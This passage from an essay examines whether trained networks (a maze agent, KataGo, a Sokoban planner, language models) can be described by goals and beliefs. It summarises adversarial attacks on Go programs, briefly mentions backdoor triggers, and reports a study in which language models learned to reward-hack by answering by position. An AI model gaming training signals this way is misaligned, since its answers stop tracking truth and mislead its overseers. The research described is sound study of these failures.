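All the pairs that fit a complete policy predict exactly the same moves, so the theorem isn't a problem for someone who only wants to predict that network. It matters to someone who wants to help the system achieve its goal, or to predict what a more capable version would do. The maze network's behaviour at forks roughly fits either a mouse that wants cheese but overlooks it at a distance, or a mouse that wants the corner but gets distracted by cheese nearby. Without their flaws, the first mouse would go for distant cheese and the second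 would ignore all cheese.

Researchers usually add the assumption that the system is rational apart from random mistakes. This excludes the second and third rows of the table, but it makes systematic mistakes look like preferences. For example, a mouse that always overlooks distant cheese would appear not to want it. Armstrong and Mindermann think people manage to interpret one another because they share further assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as a mistake. They call these assumptions normative because they can't be learned from observation alone.

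Looking at the mechanism can also help. In their example, Alice has a strong poker hand, but her opponent Bob bets as if his is stronger, and she calls. She may want his money and expect to win because her cards are good. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and expect to lose because he seems confident. The two rewards are exact opposites, but she calls either way. If we could read her algorithm, we could see whether it estimates her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's confidence, and whether she calls when that estimate is above or below one half.

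We would still need to know that a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that chance. We can check such a label by swapping activations between mazes, which tests whether the rest of the network uses a channel as the cheese's location. But the experiments on the maze network found nothing like Alice's comparison with one half, so we can't tell from them which of the two mice the network is.

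### Later work on goal misgeneralization

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the network that ran past the coin to explain goal misgeneralization. Researchers have also studied how much variety in training prevents the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced it. Rohin Shah and his co-authors later found in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the network to collect coins anywhere.

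A few varied levels are not always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built new mazes in which the cheese was usually in the top-left corner. If a share α of the training mazes has the cheese elsewhere, and each maze is scored between 0 and 1, a mouse that always goes to the corner falls short of the best possible average score by at most α. So if α is 0.01 and training stops within 0.01 of the best average, it may well produce a corner-seeker. In their experiments, ordinary training produced corner-seekers until about 10 percent of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. In a similar task, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, 1 percent was enough to avoid the same problem.

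Their remedy is to train on the mazes where the network's regret, the gap between its score and the best possible score, is largest. A network that seeks the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and a lot when it isn't, so training concentrates on the mazes that separate the two goals. With this method, 1 percent of such mazes was enough in the corner task too. The strongest version, which used exact best scores, worked at every share above zero that they tested, down to one maze in 100,000. But when the program had to estimate the best scores in a harder task with keys and chests, one of the regret-based methods did worse than ordinary training. The remedy also requires a way to find or create a maze that separates the goals, and the reward must be correct in that maze.

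If training leaves the goal open, we might still predict which one a network will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 networks to find objects with a certain shape and colour, most of them on one object first and then on another. Each network then faced mazes with pairs of objects it had never had to choose between. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each network, and assumed that the network chooses by the exponential rule used to compute MEG, with the scores as utilities and β = 1. For example, a network should choose an object that scores 2 over one that scores 1 about 73 percent of the time. After fitting the scores to three quarters of the pairs, they correctly predicted, for 89.73 percent of the remaining pairs, which object the network would choose more often. This is good evidence for goal-level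 models outside the training distribution, since 24 scores summarize choices across 276 pairs and nothing in training required those choices to be consistent. But the scores came from choices in the new mazes, so this result does not show that we can infer the goals from behaviour in training.

Brown and Young therefore also tried to predict the choices from the training history alone. Their method simulates how a few hidden values, such as the value of a shape or a colour, would change as training rewards each object. They report high accuracy, including for types of training history the method had not been fitted to. Goals from the first stage often persisted through the second, so the latest objective alone was not enough to predict the choices.

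They also found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had seen the opposite in an earlier test, where a network trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time. A rule about which feature matters more in one set of mazes may therefore fail in another.

Language models can misgeneralize in the same way. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), researchers trained models on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. Every training example was correct, but the models learned to choose answers by position, and their behaviour also shifted on kinds of data outside their training. Further training without the bias reversed the change, though unevenly.

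## Superhuman Go programs and the positions they misjudge

It was unclear whether the maze network was after the cheese or the corner. The goal to assign to a strong Go program is much clearer, because its makers trained it to win and it beats the best human players. The strongest one anybody can download is KataGo, which the programmer David Wu released in 2019. No human opponent could predict its moves from its weights, but assuming it will find a good move works very well, as it did for Dennett's chess computer.

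In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. Stones of one colour that are connected along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and an opponent who fills them all captures the group.

KataGo's network has two main outputs. The policy head gives each possible move a probability, and the value head estimates the chance of winning from the current position. A search then tries promising moves and replies, applies the value head to the positions they lead to, and chooses a move. The number of "visits" measures how much KataGo searches per move. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and training adjusted the value head to predict who would win those games. The goal-level model is therefore more than an as-if model, because part of the program actually compares moves by their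 estimated chance of winning.

### Winning with bad moves

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network for its likely replies but could not read its weights. The first version won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which worked only when KataGo searched very little. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule about passing and trained a new adversary, using about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The new adversary learned to capture groups of stones that form a closed loop.

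These are its results against KataGo without the extra rule:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3 |
| 1 million | 50 | 82 |
| 10 million | 50 | 72 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than any human at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

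The adversary is otherwise a poor player. It lost to an amateur on the research team, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it had a novice's ranking. In one typical game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90 percent before the tenth move. The adversary then placed a few stones that looked doomed, and KataGo surrounded them with a ring of its own stones. Over more than a hundred moves, the adversary surrounded the ring from outside. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. The team's Go expert thought even someone who had played for a few months might have found the saving move, but KataGo played elsewhere.

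The same adversary won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never trained against. A novice would normally win none. After studying the adversary's games, the expert, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games without computer help against a KataGo-based program that was then the strongest available on the KGS server. He also beat it after giving it nine free stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

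The assumption that KataGo wants to win predicts that it will rescue a large group when the game depends on that group and the rescue is easy. It also predicts that an amateur cannot beat KataGo when the program starts with nine free stones. The policy-level description, that KataGo misjudges looped groups, correctly predicts that it will ignore the danger to such a group, with or without the free stones.

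### Why more search did not fix it

KataGo lost even though it searches through the consequences of its moves, a general procedure that might have kept the goal-level model accurate in new situations. The search cannot follow every line to the end of the game, so it relies on the value head's estimate wherever it stops. If the value head rates the ring as safe until just before the capture, the search has to look ahead as far as the capture to find the problem.

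The adversary's training made the capture harder to foresee through search. In games the adversary won against KataGo with little search, the last chance to save the ring came an average of about 6.4 moves before the capture. In games it won against KataGo with ten million visits, that chance came about 8.4 moves before. With ten plausible moves at each turn, there are 100 million ways to play the next eight moves. KataGo's search is selective and doesn't need to try them all, but it spends few visits on lines the network rates as unimportant.

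More search helps in some positions but not others. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it ranked a winning move first in eight of them. They also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move. Even with a billion visits, it chose a losing move in all five.

Such a rare flaw lost few games in training, so there was little pressure to remove it. Suppose a program wins 99 percent of ordinary games but only 3 percent of games in which a large ring forms. If rings form in one game in 1,000, the program wins 98.9 percent overall, and repairing the flaw would add less than a tenth of a point. An opponent who can produce a ring in every game lowers the program's win rate to 3 percent. Nobody planted this weakness, unlike the triggers in the backdoored language models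 discussed later.

### What changes when a loop closes

Wang and colleagues compared pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a closed ring and one with a broken ring, to find where the misjudgement arises. In one pair, the positions differed only in the colour of a single stone. This didn't affect the liberties or the best next moves, and it changed the score by at most one point, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

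When the ring closed, two or three channels in the 26th of the network's roughly 40 layers changed across the whole board. Earlier layers showed no comparable pattern. When the researchers made a similar small change to a ring that was already broken, those channels showed no unusual change. The same channels also differed between the original KataGo and a version retrained on looped groups.

These comparisons are good evidence that the closed loop matters, rather than some other feature of the adversary's strange games. They are weaker evidence about the mechanism, because Wang and colleagues did not edit the channels to see whether KataGo's moves changed, as Mini and colleagues did with the maze network. Wang and colleagues also caution that the root cause may lie in earlier layers.

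In a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, Wu said he suspected that the network judges groups with a simple procedure that passes liberty counts from stone to stone. This would work in more than 99.9 percent of cases, so training would do little to change it. For example, adding up the liberties along an open chain of stones might give the right total, but in a closed ring the count could go round and include the same liberties again. The network might then count six liberties for a ring that has two. Wu was more than 70 percent confident that something like this, combined with a shortage of looped groups in the training games, explained the problem.

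### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08 percent of KataGo's training games from positions with looped groups, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against a retrained KataGo, it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits, again by capturing looped groups.

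Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. A new adversary beat the December 2023 network in 65 percent of games at 4,096 visits. At 65,536 visits, the network lost only 27 percent, according to *Beyond the Board*. Wu added positions from this attack to the training data, and the researchers trained another adversary, which used larger, more oblong rings and beat the May 2024 network in 56 percent of games at 65,536 visits. Because both the adversary and the network changed, we can't tell from these figures whether KataGo was becoming easier or harder to beat.

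The second defence, an arms race, made attacks harder but did not stop them. For nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained KataGo against an adversary and the adversary against KataGo. The final KataGo could usually beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary, trained against that final version, still won 42 percent of games at 65,536 visits. Another adversary, which had not taken part in the earlier rounds, won 81 percent at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096.

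The third defence used a different kind of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suspected that this design encouraged local counting. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program built on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It lost 78 percent of games at 65,536 visits to an adversary that used loops. The convolutional design therefore can't be the whole explanation, though the shortage of looped groups in self-play still could be. The description "it misjudges looped groups" was accurate for both networks, even though the explanation based on convolution can't account for the transformer's losses.

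But a narrow description of one failure can be very accurate and still miss others, and that statement did not cover another weakness that Tseng and colleagues found. Many versions of the rules forbid a move that recreates an earlier board position. In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones in a situation where this rule prevents it from taking one back. The attack involves no loop, and it beat the December 2023 network in 91 percent of games at 512 visits. Commenting on *Beyond the Board*, Wu reported that the network's predictions in these positions did not vary when he changed the rule.

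### KataGo in 2026

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a public match with a two-stone handicap in his favour. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) attributes his win in the deciding game to calm territorial play, and KataGo apparently did not lose the match because of loops. The result is some evidence about KataGo's strength, but little evidence about whether its old weakness with loops remains.

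KataGo now also has transformer networks. AI Sensei, a company that sells analysis of Go games, reports in *Transformers are here* that these networks misread complicated fights less often. However, a stronger program may still be vulnerable to an opponent trained to beat it. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) found that a network combining convolutional and transformer layers lost less often to a loop-making adversary but remained vulnerable. The latest published win rates for newly trained adversaries seem to be from 2024, so it is unclear how often a new adversary would beat the current networks.

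### Did KataGo have a false belief?

A defender of the goal-level model can reply that KataGo wanted to win all along but was wrong about the ring. The value head supports this reply because it provides evidence of the supposed belief that is separate from the moves. In the games that Wang and colleagues examined, KataGo's estimate of its chances typically stayed above 99 percent for most of the game, and often collapsed only one move before the capture. A player that confident could sensibly ignore the ring. If the estimate had fallen to 5 percent and KataGo had still passed up an easy rescue, it would have been much harder to maintain that it was trying to win.

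The repaired model is also more useful than the statement that KataGo misjudges looped groups, because we can use it to predict where KataGo will play instead. If we assume that KataGo wants to win and believes the ring is safe, we can predict that it will keep making good moves on the rest of the board.

But nobody would have attributed this belief to KataGo before seeing it lose. By Dennett's recipe, KataGo ought to know that the ring is in danger, because the ring and its liberties are visible on the board and KataGo had far more practice at Go than any person, but the resulting prediction fails. Reading the value head in advance would not have helped much either, since an estimate of 99 percent looks the same whether it is right or wrong. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo for years, yet Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the weakness before.

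The false belief, once identified, did predict new cases, including Pelrine's wins against other programs, but it worked less well for the retrained networks. A person who learns that a ring can die will usually apply the lesson to rings of any size, and Tseng and colleagues note that novices can easily learn the defence. The retrained networks coped with the rings they had already encountered but lost to others that a human would consider only slightly different. To predict their play, we would have to attribute a separate belief about each kind of ring, and discover most of those beliefs through further defeats. Each new exception would make the description longer, as it does with the list of wrong dots in Dennett's frame.

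We can work out some of a system's false beliefs from how it was trained. During self-play, KataGo's search predicts the opponent's replies with KataGo's own network, as if it believed that everyone plays as well as it does. We could infer that it won't gamble on the opponent making a mistake when it is behind. Shin told The Korea Times that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks even when it is losing. This fits the inference, although it is one player's impression.

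Knowing that KataGo learned through self-play would not have led anyone to the rings in the same way. Someone could have warned in 2019 that its estimates were less reliable in positions its training games rarely produced. But there are an enormous number of such positions, and KataGo plays very well in most of the ones people have tried.

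## A Sokoban network found to plan internally

In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind introduced a network that played the puzzle game Sokoban as if it had a planner. Nobody had built one into it, whereas KataGo's makers built a search into their program. Other researchers have since found plans in the Sokoban network's activations.

In Sokoban, a player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The levels in these studies usually have four boxes and a playing area of 8 × 8 squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner is stuck, and one careless push can make the level impossible to finish.

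Training rewarded the network for placing boxes and finishing levels and penalized it slightly for every step. The network is "model-free", meaning it has no built-in simulator for trying out moves. It has three layers, each with 32 channels that cover the board square by square, and it runs through all three layers three times before each move. It also keeps values from one run to the next, so it could work on a plan over several moves. But it could have learned many rules for reacting to the current position instead, such as "push a box towards the nearest target unless a wall is in the way".

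Both descriptions predict that the network will solve most ordinary levels. Guez's team also found that it solved more of them when it had to wait a few steps before moving. We would expect this of a planner, but a set of rules that needs several runs to settle on an answer might improve too.

### Reading the plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for planning. The network must form sequences of future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and choose its moves because of them.

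They trained two kinds of probe on the network's activations. For each square, one predicted whether the player would step onto it later in the level, and from which direction. The other predicted whether the player would push a box off it, and which way. Each probe took as input only the 32 activations at the matching position in one layer. It had five possible outputs (four directions and "never") and therefore 160 weights, which gave it little capacity to solve the puzzle by itself. Probes given the board instead of the activations did far worse.

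Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The researchers could watch several of these paths grow at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one level, the decoded plan first sent a box along an obvious route that was blocked, then changed to a longer one. In another, it changed which target the box would go to. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is qualitative and depends on examples like these. The effect of extra time is better measured. When the researchers held the player still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra runs, the decoded plan better matched what the player later did.

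Bush and colleagues compare the process to bidirectional search, in which a program can save a lot of work by looking for a route from both ends. If every step offers three options and the route has ten steps, a search from one end may have to consider 3¹⁰ = 59,049 paths. Searching five steps from each end involves only 2 × 3⁵ = 486 paths.

### Changing the plan

To test whether the plan causes the moves, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. Without edits, the network takes the short route. They added the pattern that a probe had learned for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the player then solved the level by the long route. They tried this on 200 levels where the player had two routes and 200 where a box did, and repeated the edits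 with random vectors of similar size.

| Layer edited | Player's route (%) | Player's route, random vectors (%) | Box's route (%) | Box's route, random vectors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The results for random vectors varied widely between sets, but the probes' patterns did better on average at every layer. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the rest of the decoded plan also changed to follow the long route. This is stronger evidence than the edits to the maze network, because here the researchers changed a sequence of intended moves, not just the apparent location of a target.

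These levels were simple and hand-made. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI ran a harder test on standard levels that a greedy player cannot solve. Their probe predicted at least 90 percent of box moves 50 steps before they happened. When they edited the network's activations to send a box in a different direction, it went that way 49 percent of the time on average.

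Many of the failures involved pushes that would have got a box stuck. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the success rate rose to 82.5 percent. When they stopped editing, the network usually went back to a better plan. We would expect this if the network keeps revising its plan to solve the level, whereas a fixed table of reactions would not explain it well.

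Edits to the player's own path did much worse on these levels, succeeding 7 percent of the time on average, or 21 percent by the looser count. The two teams used different editing methods and different levels, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, the near-perfect results on hand-made levels overstate how well such edits work in general.

### Pacing

The player sometimes walks in a circle and returns to its starting point without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues found that this usually gives the network time to improve its plan. Each step loses 0.1 points, so the circling looks like a mistake if we assume that the network's goal is to finish the level in as few steps as possible.

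Most of the circles began in the first five steps of a level. The decoded plans were worse than usual when a circle began, and improved about 60 percent faster during circles than at other times. Making the network wait for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. When the researchers replaced individual circles with an equal amount of waiting, the player followed the same path as before for 30 steps or more in at least 60 percent of levels. They also trained new networks with a smaller penalty for standing still than for walking. These networks stood still more often, but spent roughly the same total time circling or standing.

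A goal-level model can account for pacing if it includes the time the network needs to compute. Finishing a level earns 10 points. Pacing for six steps loses 0.6 points, so it is worthwhile if it raises the chance of finishing by more than six percentage points. But we would have no reason to include computing time without some evidence that the network needs several steps to complete a plan. Guez's experiment with waiting gave a hint of this, and the probes let researchers see the plan improving.

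### How the paths grow

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, could read most of the plan without probes. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 are path channels, which represent future moves. In a channel for "box goes right", for example, a high value at a square means that a box there will go right. Wiping the memory of the path channels before each update caused a 57.6 percent drop in the solve rate, while wiping the other 37 channels caused a drop of 10.5 percent. Wiping 37 path channels chosen at random still caused a drop of 41.3 percent, so the difference in number explains only part of the gap.

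The network builds its paths with kernels, which are small grids of weights that it applies at every square:

1. Some kernels detect boxes, targets and the player, and start short paths beside them.
2. Others extend the paths a little on each run, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. The kernels that continue in a straight line are stronger than those that turn.
3. Obstacles produce negative values. The extension kernels pass these back along a path, so a dead end weakens the moves that led to it and another path can take over.
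4. If two directions compete at one square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

To test the last step, the researchers used a level with two equally good routes for a box, one going down first and the other going right first. Normally one route soon displaced the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

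This account also partly explains why edits to the player's path often failed. The channels for that path affect the next move only when the player is not pushing a box. Editing those channels directly worked 53 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for edits using the earlier probes. The probes had also given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan, so they were more useful for predicting the player's path than for changing it.

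It is less clear whether the network searches. In 2024 the FAR.AI team defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not do this. They had found no stored value for each plan, and the network's need for thinking time did not track the amount of work done by a standard search algorithm.

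In 2025 the team called the network a "mesa-optimizer", a term that Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. They argued that the strength of a path works somewhat like a value, because targets strengthen it and obstacles weaken it. The label is reasonable if any procedure that builds and compares routes to a goal counts as optimization. But the strengths don't include the penalty for each step, so the network is not comparing the rewards it received in training.

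### Where the goal gives the wrong prediction

Each step lowers the score, so a goal-level model predicts that the network will take the shorter of two routes. The mechanism implies that it will take whichever route connects a box to a target first. The shorter route usually connects first, so the two predictions rarely differ. Taufeeque and colleagues used their knowledge of the mechanism to produce a case where the network took the longer route.

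The two descriptions lead to different predictions on large boards, even when nobody edits the plan. The part of the network that turns its final activations into a move works only on boards of the original size, so in 2024 the team replaced it with a simpler readout. The network then solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than its training levels in both dimensions. In long zigzag corridors, which are easy for a person to follow, it solved every level up to 15 × 15 but failed from 16 × 16 upwards, however much computing time it had.

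If we knew only the network's apparent goal of solving the level and that it plans better with more time, we would expect extra time to help in a long corridor. The mechanism suggests a different remedy, because the network has to keep a path stable while extending it. The team later made the extension kernels 1.4 times as strong, which stabilized longer paths and let the network solve a 40 × 40 level.

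The goal-level model did better under milder changes. Bush and colleagues give examples of the network forming sensible plans in levels with extra boxes and targets, and in levels where walls appeared or disappeared during play. This fits the hypothesis that a goal remains a good predictor outside training when the network has learned a general procedure, though the zigzag levels show that the procedure can have a limited range. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

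### What a general agent must know about its world

Finding the plans in one small network took several years of work. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, anyone who can question it can recover a model of its environment from its choices, without examining its internals.

The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The probabilities of moving between states never change, some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other, and the agent can see which state it is in. The agent takes goals as instructions and follows a deterministic policy. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as "fetch the key, then open the door", or a choice between several sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at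 least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ measures its regret.

Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The agent's choices then give an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If P is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the estimate is within 0.075 of the truth. At n = 401, the maximum error is half as large. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the error at n = 101 can be 0.015, which is more than the probability itself, so a capable agent can be ignorant of rare events.

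The proof works by offering the agent a choice. Suppose that pressing a lever opens a door with an unknown probability p. We ask the agent to achieve either of two things:

- turn left first, then press the lever 20 times and have the door open at most k times;
- turn right first, then press the lever 20 times and have the door open more than k times.

The agent's first move shows which option it is pursuing, and a competent agent has to pursue the likelier one. If p is 0.35, the chance of at most 6 openings is 42 percent and the chance of at most 7 is 60 percent. The agent will therefore turn right when k is 6 or less and left when k is 7 or more, and we can estimate p as 7/20. An agent with δ = 0.2 would have to make the same choices, because the worse option is always more than 20 percent less likely to succeed than the better one.

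*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment. For these agents, δ has to be below one half, because an agent that flips a coin between the two options always has at least half the best possible chance of success, but we learn nothing from its first move. Cifuentes also shows that, for deterministic agents, goals offering just two sequences of events are enough.

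The extension to partial observability depends on stating the goals in terms of the world's true state. An agent might achieve such a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals are stated in terms of what the agent observes, even an optimal agent need not know the underlying world. The result might also fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly, because in the proof the agent can wander at random until it reaches the right state.

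These theorems somewhat weaken the case for Milton Friedman's indifference to mechanism. His co-author Savage had proved that anyone whose choices satisfy certain rules of consistency acts as if they were maximizing expected utility, given some set of beliefs. But as Richens and colleagues point out, we may be able to assign such beliefs even to a purely random policy, so they need not reflect anything the agent has learned. Their own theorem concerns the true probabilities. If a billiard player could carry out, almost as well as possible, any sequence of shots we asked for, we could extract information about how the balls move from his choices, so he would actually have that information rather than merely act as if he did.

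Friedman could still be indifferent to how the player chooses shots. The theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. The procedure for recovering the model relies only on the agent's choices, so it would work just as well on a player who had memorized the right shot for every request.

We can also learn little from the theorem about narrow agents. The Sokoban network takes no instructions, so we can't ask it to choose between two goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that no procedure can recover even a rough model from the choices of agents that are optimal only at goals about the immediate result of their next action.

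A language model that follows instructions is closer to the kind of agent they describe. But the real world is not finite and unchanging, and no current model comes close to the best possible performance on every long goal. The second problem may be less serious than it looks, because in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the researchers recovered a fairly accurate model from agents that failed completely at some goals but did well on average.

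### Whether mechanism matters once behaviour is known

The memorizing billiard player resembles a machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in 1981. Block's machine stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. To reply, it finds one that begins like the conversation so far and prints the next line. It would talk as well as a person, but Block held that the only intelligence was that of the people who wrote the stored conversations. He concluded that whether a system is intelligent depends on how it produces its behaviour. On Dennett's later view, the machine would have beliefs, because we could predict its behaviour so well by taking the intentional stance.

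A common reply is that the table would be far too large to exist. A Sokoban board with no inner walls allows about 24 trillion arrangements of four boxes, four targets and a player. The network has only about 1.3 million weights, so it has to use a more compact method. This makes Block's case a poor guide to real networks, though it does not refute his argument, which needed only a conceivable machine.

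Block's question also differed from the question of prediction. We could predict a network from a complete table of what it would do in each situation, but like Hausman's car buyer, we see only a small sample of its behaviour. Even with a complete table, we could not predict what the network would do after someone edited it.

Daniel Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that looking inside is not enough either. Some researchers call a state inside a language model a belief because it tracks the truth and affects the output, but it might instead be what philosophers call acceptance. For the purposes of a trial, a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent without believing it. Either state would guide what she says in court, but acceptance depends on her role and the stakes, while a belief should stay the same across settings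 and respond to evidence. To tell them apart, we have to vary the setting and watch what she does. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes can make this distinction.

They borrow two examples from a 2017 paper by the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues. Someone who studied an ostrich feather in isolation would be unlikely to discover flight. In the other example, researchers studying weakly electric fish had been applying electrical signals to the fish's whole body. By watching the fish hunt, they learned that prey produce much more local signals, which led them to a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

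The work on Sokoban supports part of this argument. Researchers looked for plans because the network's behaviour had suggested planning, and they judged their edits by what the player did. The edits to the player's path seemed almost perfect until another team tried similar ones on harder levels. But behaviour had not settled whether the network was planning or reacting, and researchers needed probes and edits to make progress on that question. Friedman and Duede accept that research on mechanisms is useful, but they think it is probably not the largest part of the answer. The Sokoban case gives no clear reason to rank evidence from behaviour above evidence from mechanisms, or the reverse.

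A full account of a network's mechanism would still leave room to explain its behaviour by its beliefs and goals. People often suggest otherwise by saying that a language model is "just" predicting the next word. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, responds with a distinction from the vision scientist David Marr, who analysed information-processing systems at three levels: what a system is for, what procedure it follows, and what physically carries out the procedure. An account at one level does not compete with an account at another. For example, we can explain how people detect temperature by describing nerve cells and still say that they are checking whether it is too hot. Likewise, the Sokoban network's kernels explain how it gets boxes onto targets, which is compatible with saying that it is trying to get them there.

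Shevlin thinks that some mental concepts are "deep", meaning that they apply only if the right kind of mechanism is present, so he does not accept every description in mental terms. For instance, some people report no mental images but can still judge accurately whether two objects are rotated copies of each other. We say that they do the task without imagery, not that they have another kind of imagery. Shevlin suggests that belief and desire are "shallow" concepts, which depend less on the mechanism.

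On this view, part of the disagreement about the Sokoban network is about what must happen inside a system for it to count as planning. If a planner is any system whose behaviour we can predict by assuming that it plans, Guez's experiments already gave good evidence of planning in 2019. Bush's definition also requires internal plans that cause the moves, and the FAR.AI team's definition of search requires the network to compare the predicted outcomes of several plans.

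## Utility functions fitted to language models' choices

The makers of the Sokoban network chose its task, so researchers knew which goal to test it against. But a language model can answer questions about almost anything, and nobody knows in advance which goal, if any, would predict its answers. Economists have a similar problem with shoppers. They use a method called revealed preference to infer a ranking of outcomes from choices alone, and several research groups have now applied it to language models.

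### Purchases that no utility function fits

Suppose a buyer chooses amounts of two goods on two occasions. When the goods cost 1 and 2 per unit, the buyer takes 2 units of the first and 4 of the second. When they cost 2 and 1, the buyer takes 4 units of the first and 2 of the second. Each purchase costs 10, and the other bundle would have cost only 8 each time. The buyer could first have had the other bundle with money left over, so that choice implies a preference for (2, 4) over (4, 2). The second choice implies the opposite. If more of each good is always better, no utility function fits both choices.

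The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that some utility function fits a finite set of purchases if and only if the purchases contain no contradiction of this kind. Let pₜ be the prices on occasion t and xₜ the bundle the buyer took. If pₜ·xₜ ≥ pₜ·xₛ, the buyer could have afforded xₛ, so xₜ must be at least as good. If the inequality is strict, xₜ must be better. A contradiction is a chain of these comparisons that leads from a bundle back to itself and includes at least one strict comparison.

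Few people are perfectly consistent, so Afriat also proposed an index of how close a buyer comes to consistency. We multiply every budget by a number e, no greater than 1, before making the comparisons. The index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. In the example, each choice implies a strict preference as long as 10e is more than 8, so the index is 0.8. One can think of the buyer as wasting up to 20 percent of their money.

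The objection that any behaviour maximizes something does not apply to the theorem, because the utility function can depend only on the amounts bought and has to increase with them. The test can still be easy to pass. If the buyer had taken (6, 2) and then (2, 6), each purchase would again have cost 10, but the other bundle would have cost 14 at the same prices. Neither choice would have shown which bundle the buyer prefers, so the index would be 1. A buyer who always spends half their money on each good also has an index of 1 at any prices, because this rule picks the same bundles as maximizing the product of the two quantities.

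Yiting Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a test of this kind in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023). The model divided budgets between investments, between payments now and later, between itself and another person, and between foods. Its index was close to 1, higher than that of people who made the same kinds of choices. The result is now mainly of historical interest because the model is several generations old. Later researchers found that models chose less consistently when the prompt assigned them a role, so a high index under one prompt may not carry over to another.

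### A scale of utilities from A-or-B answers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, extended the method beyond things that can be bought. They wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. In each prompt, they gave the model two outcomes, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, usually ten times, and recorded how often the model picked each outcome. These are stated preferences, because the model doesn't receive the outcomes it picks.

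The researchers then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random number that varies around a mean μ with variance σ². The predicted probability that a model picks outcome x over outcome y is

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

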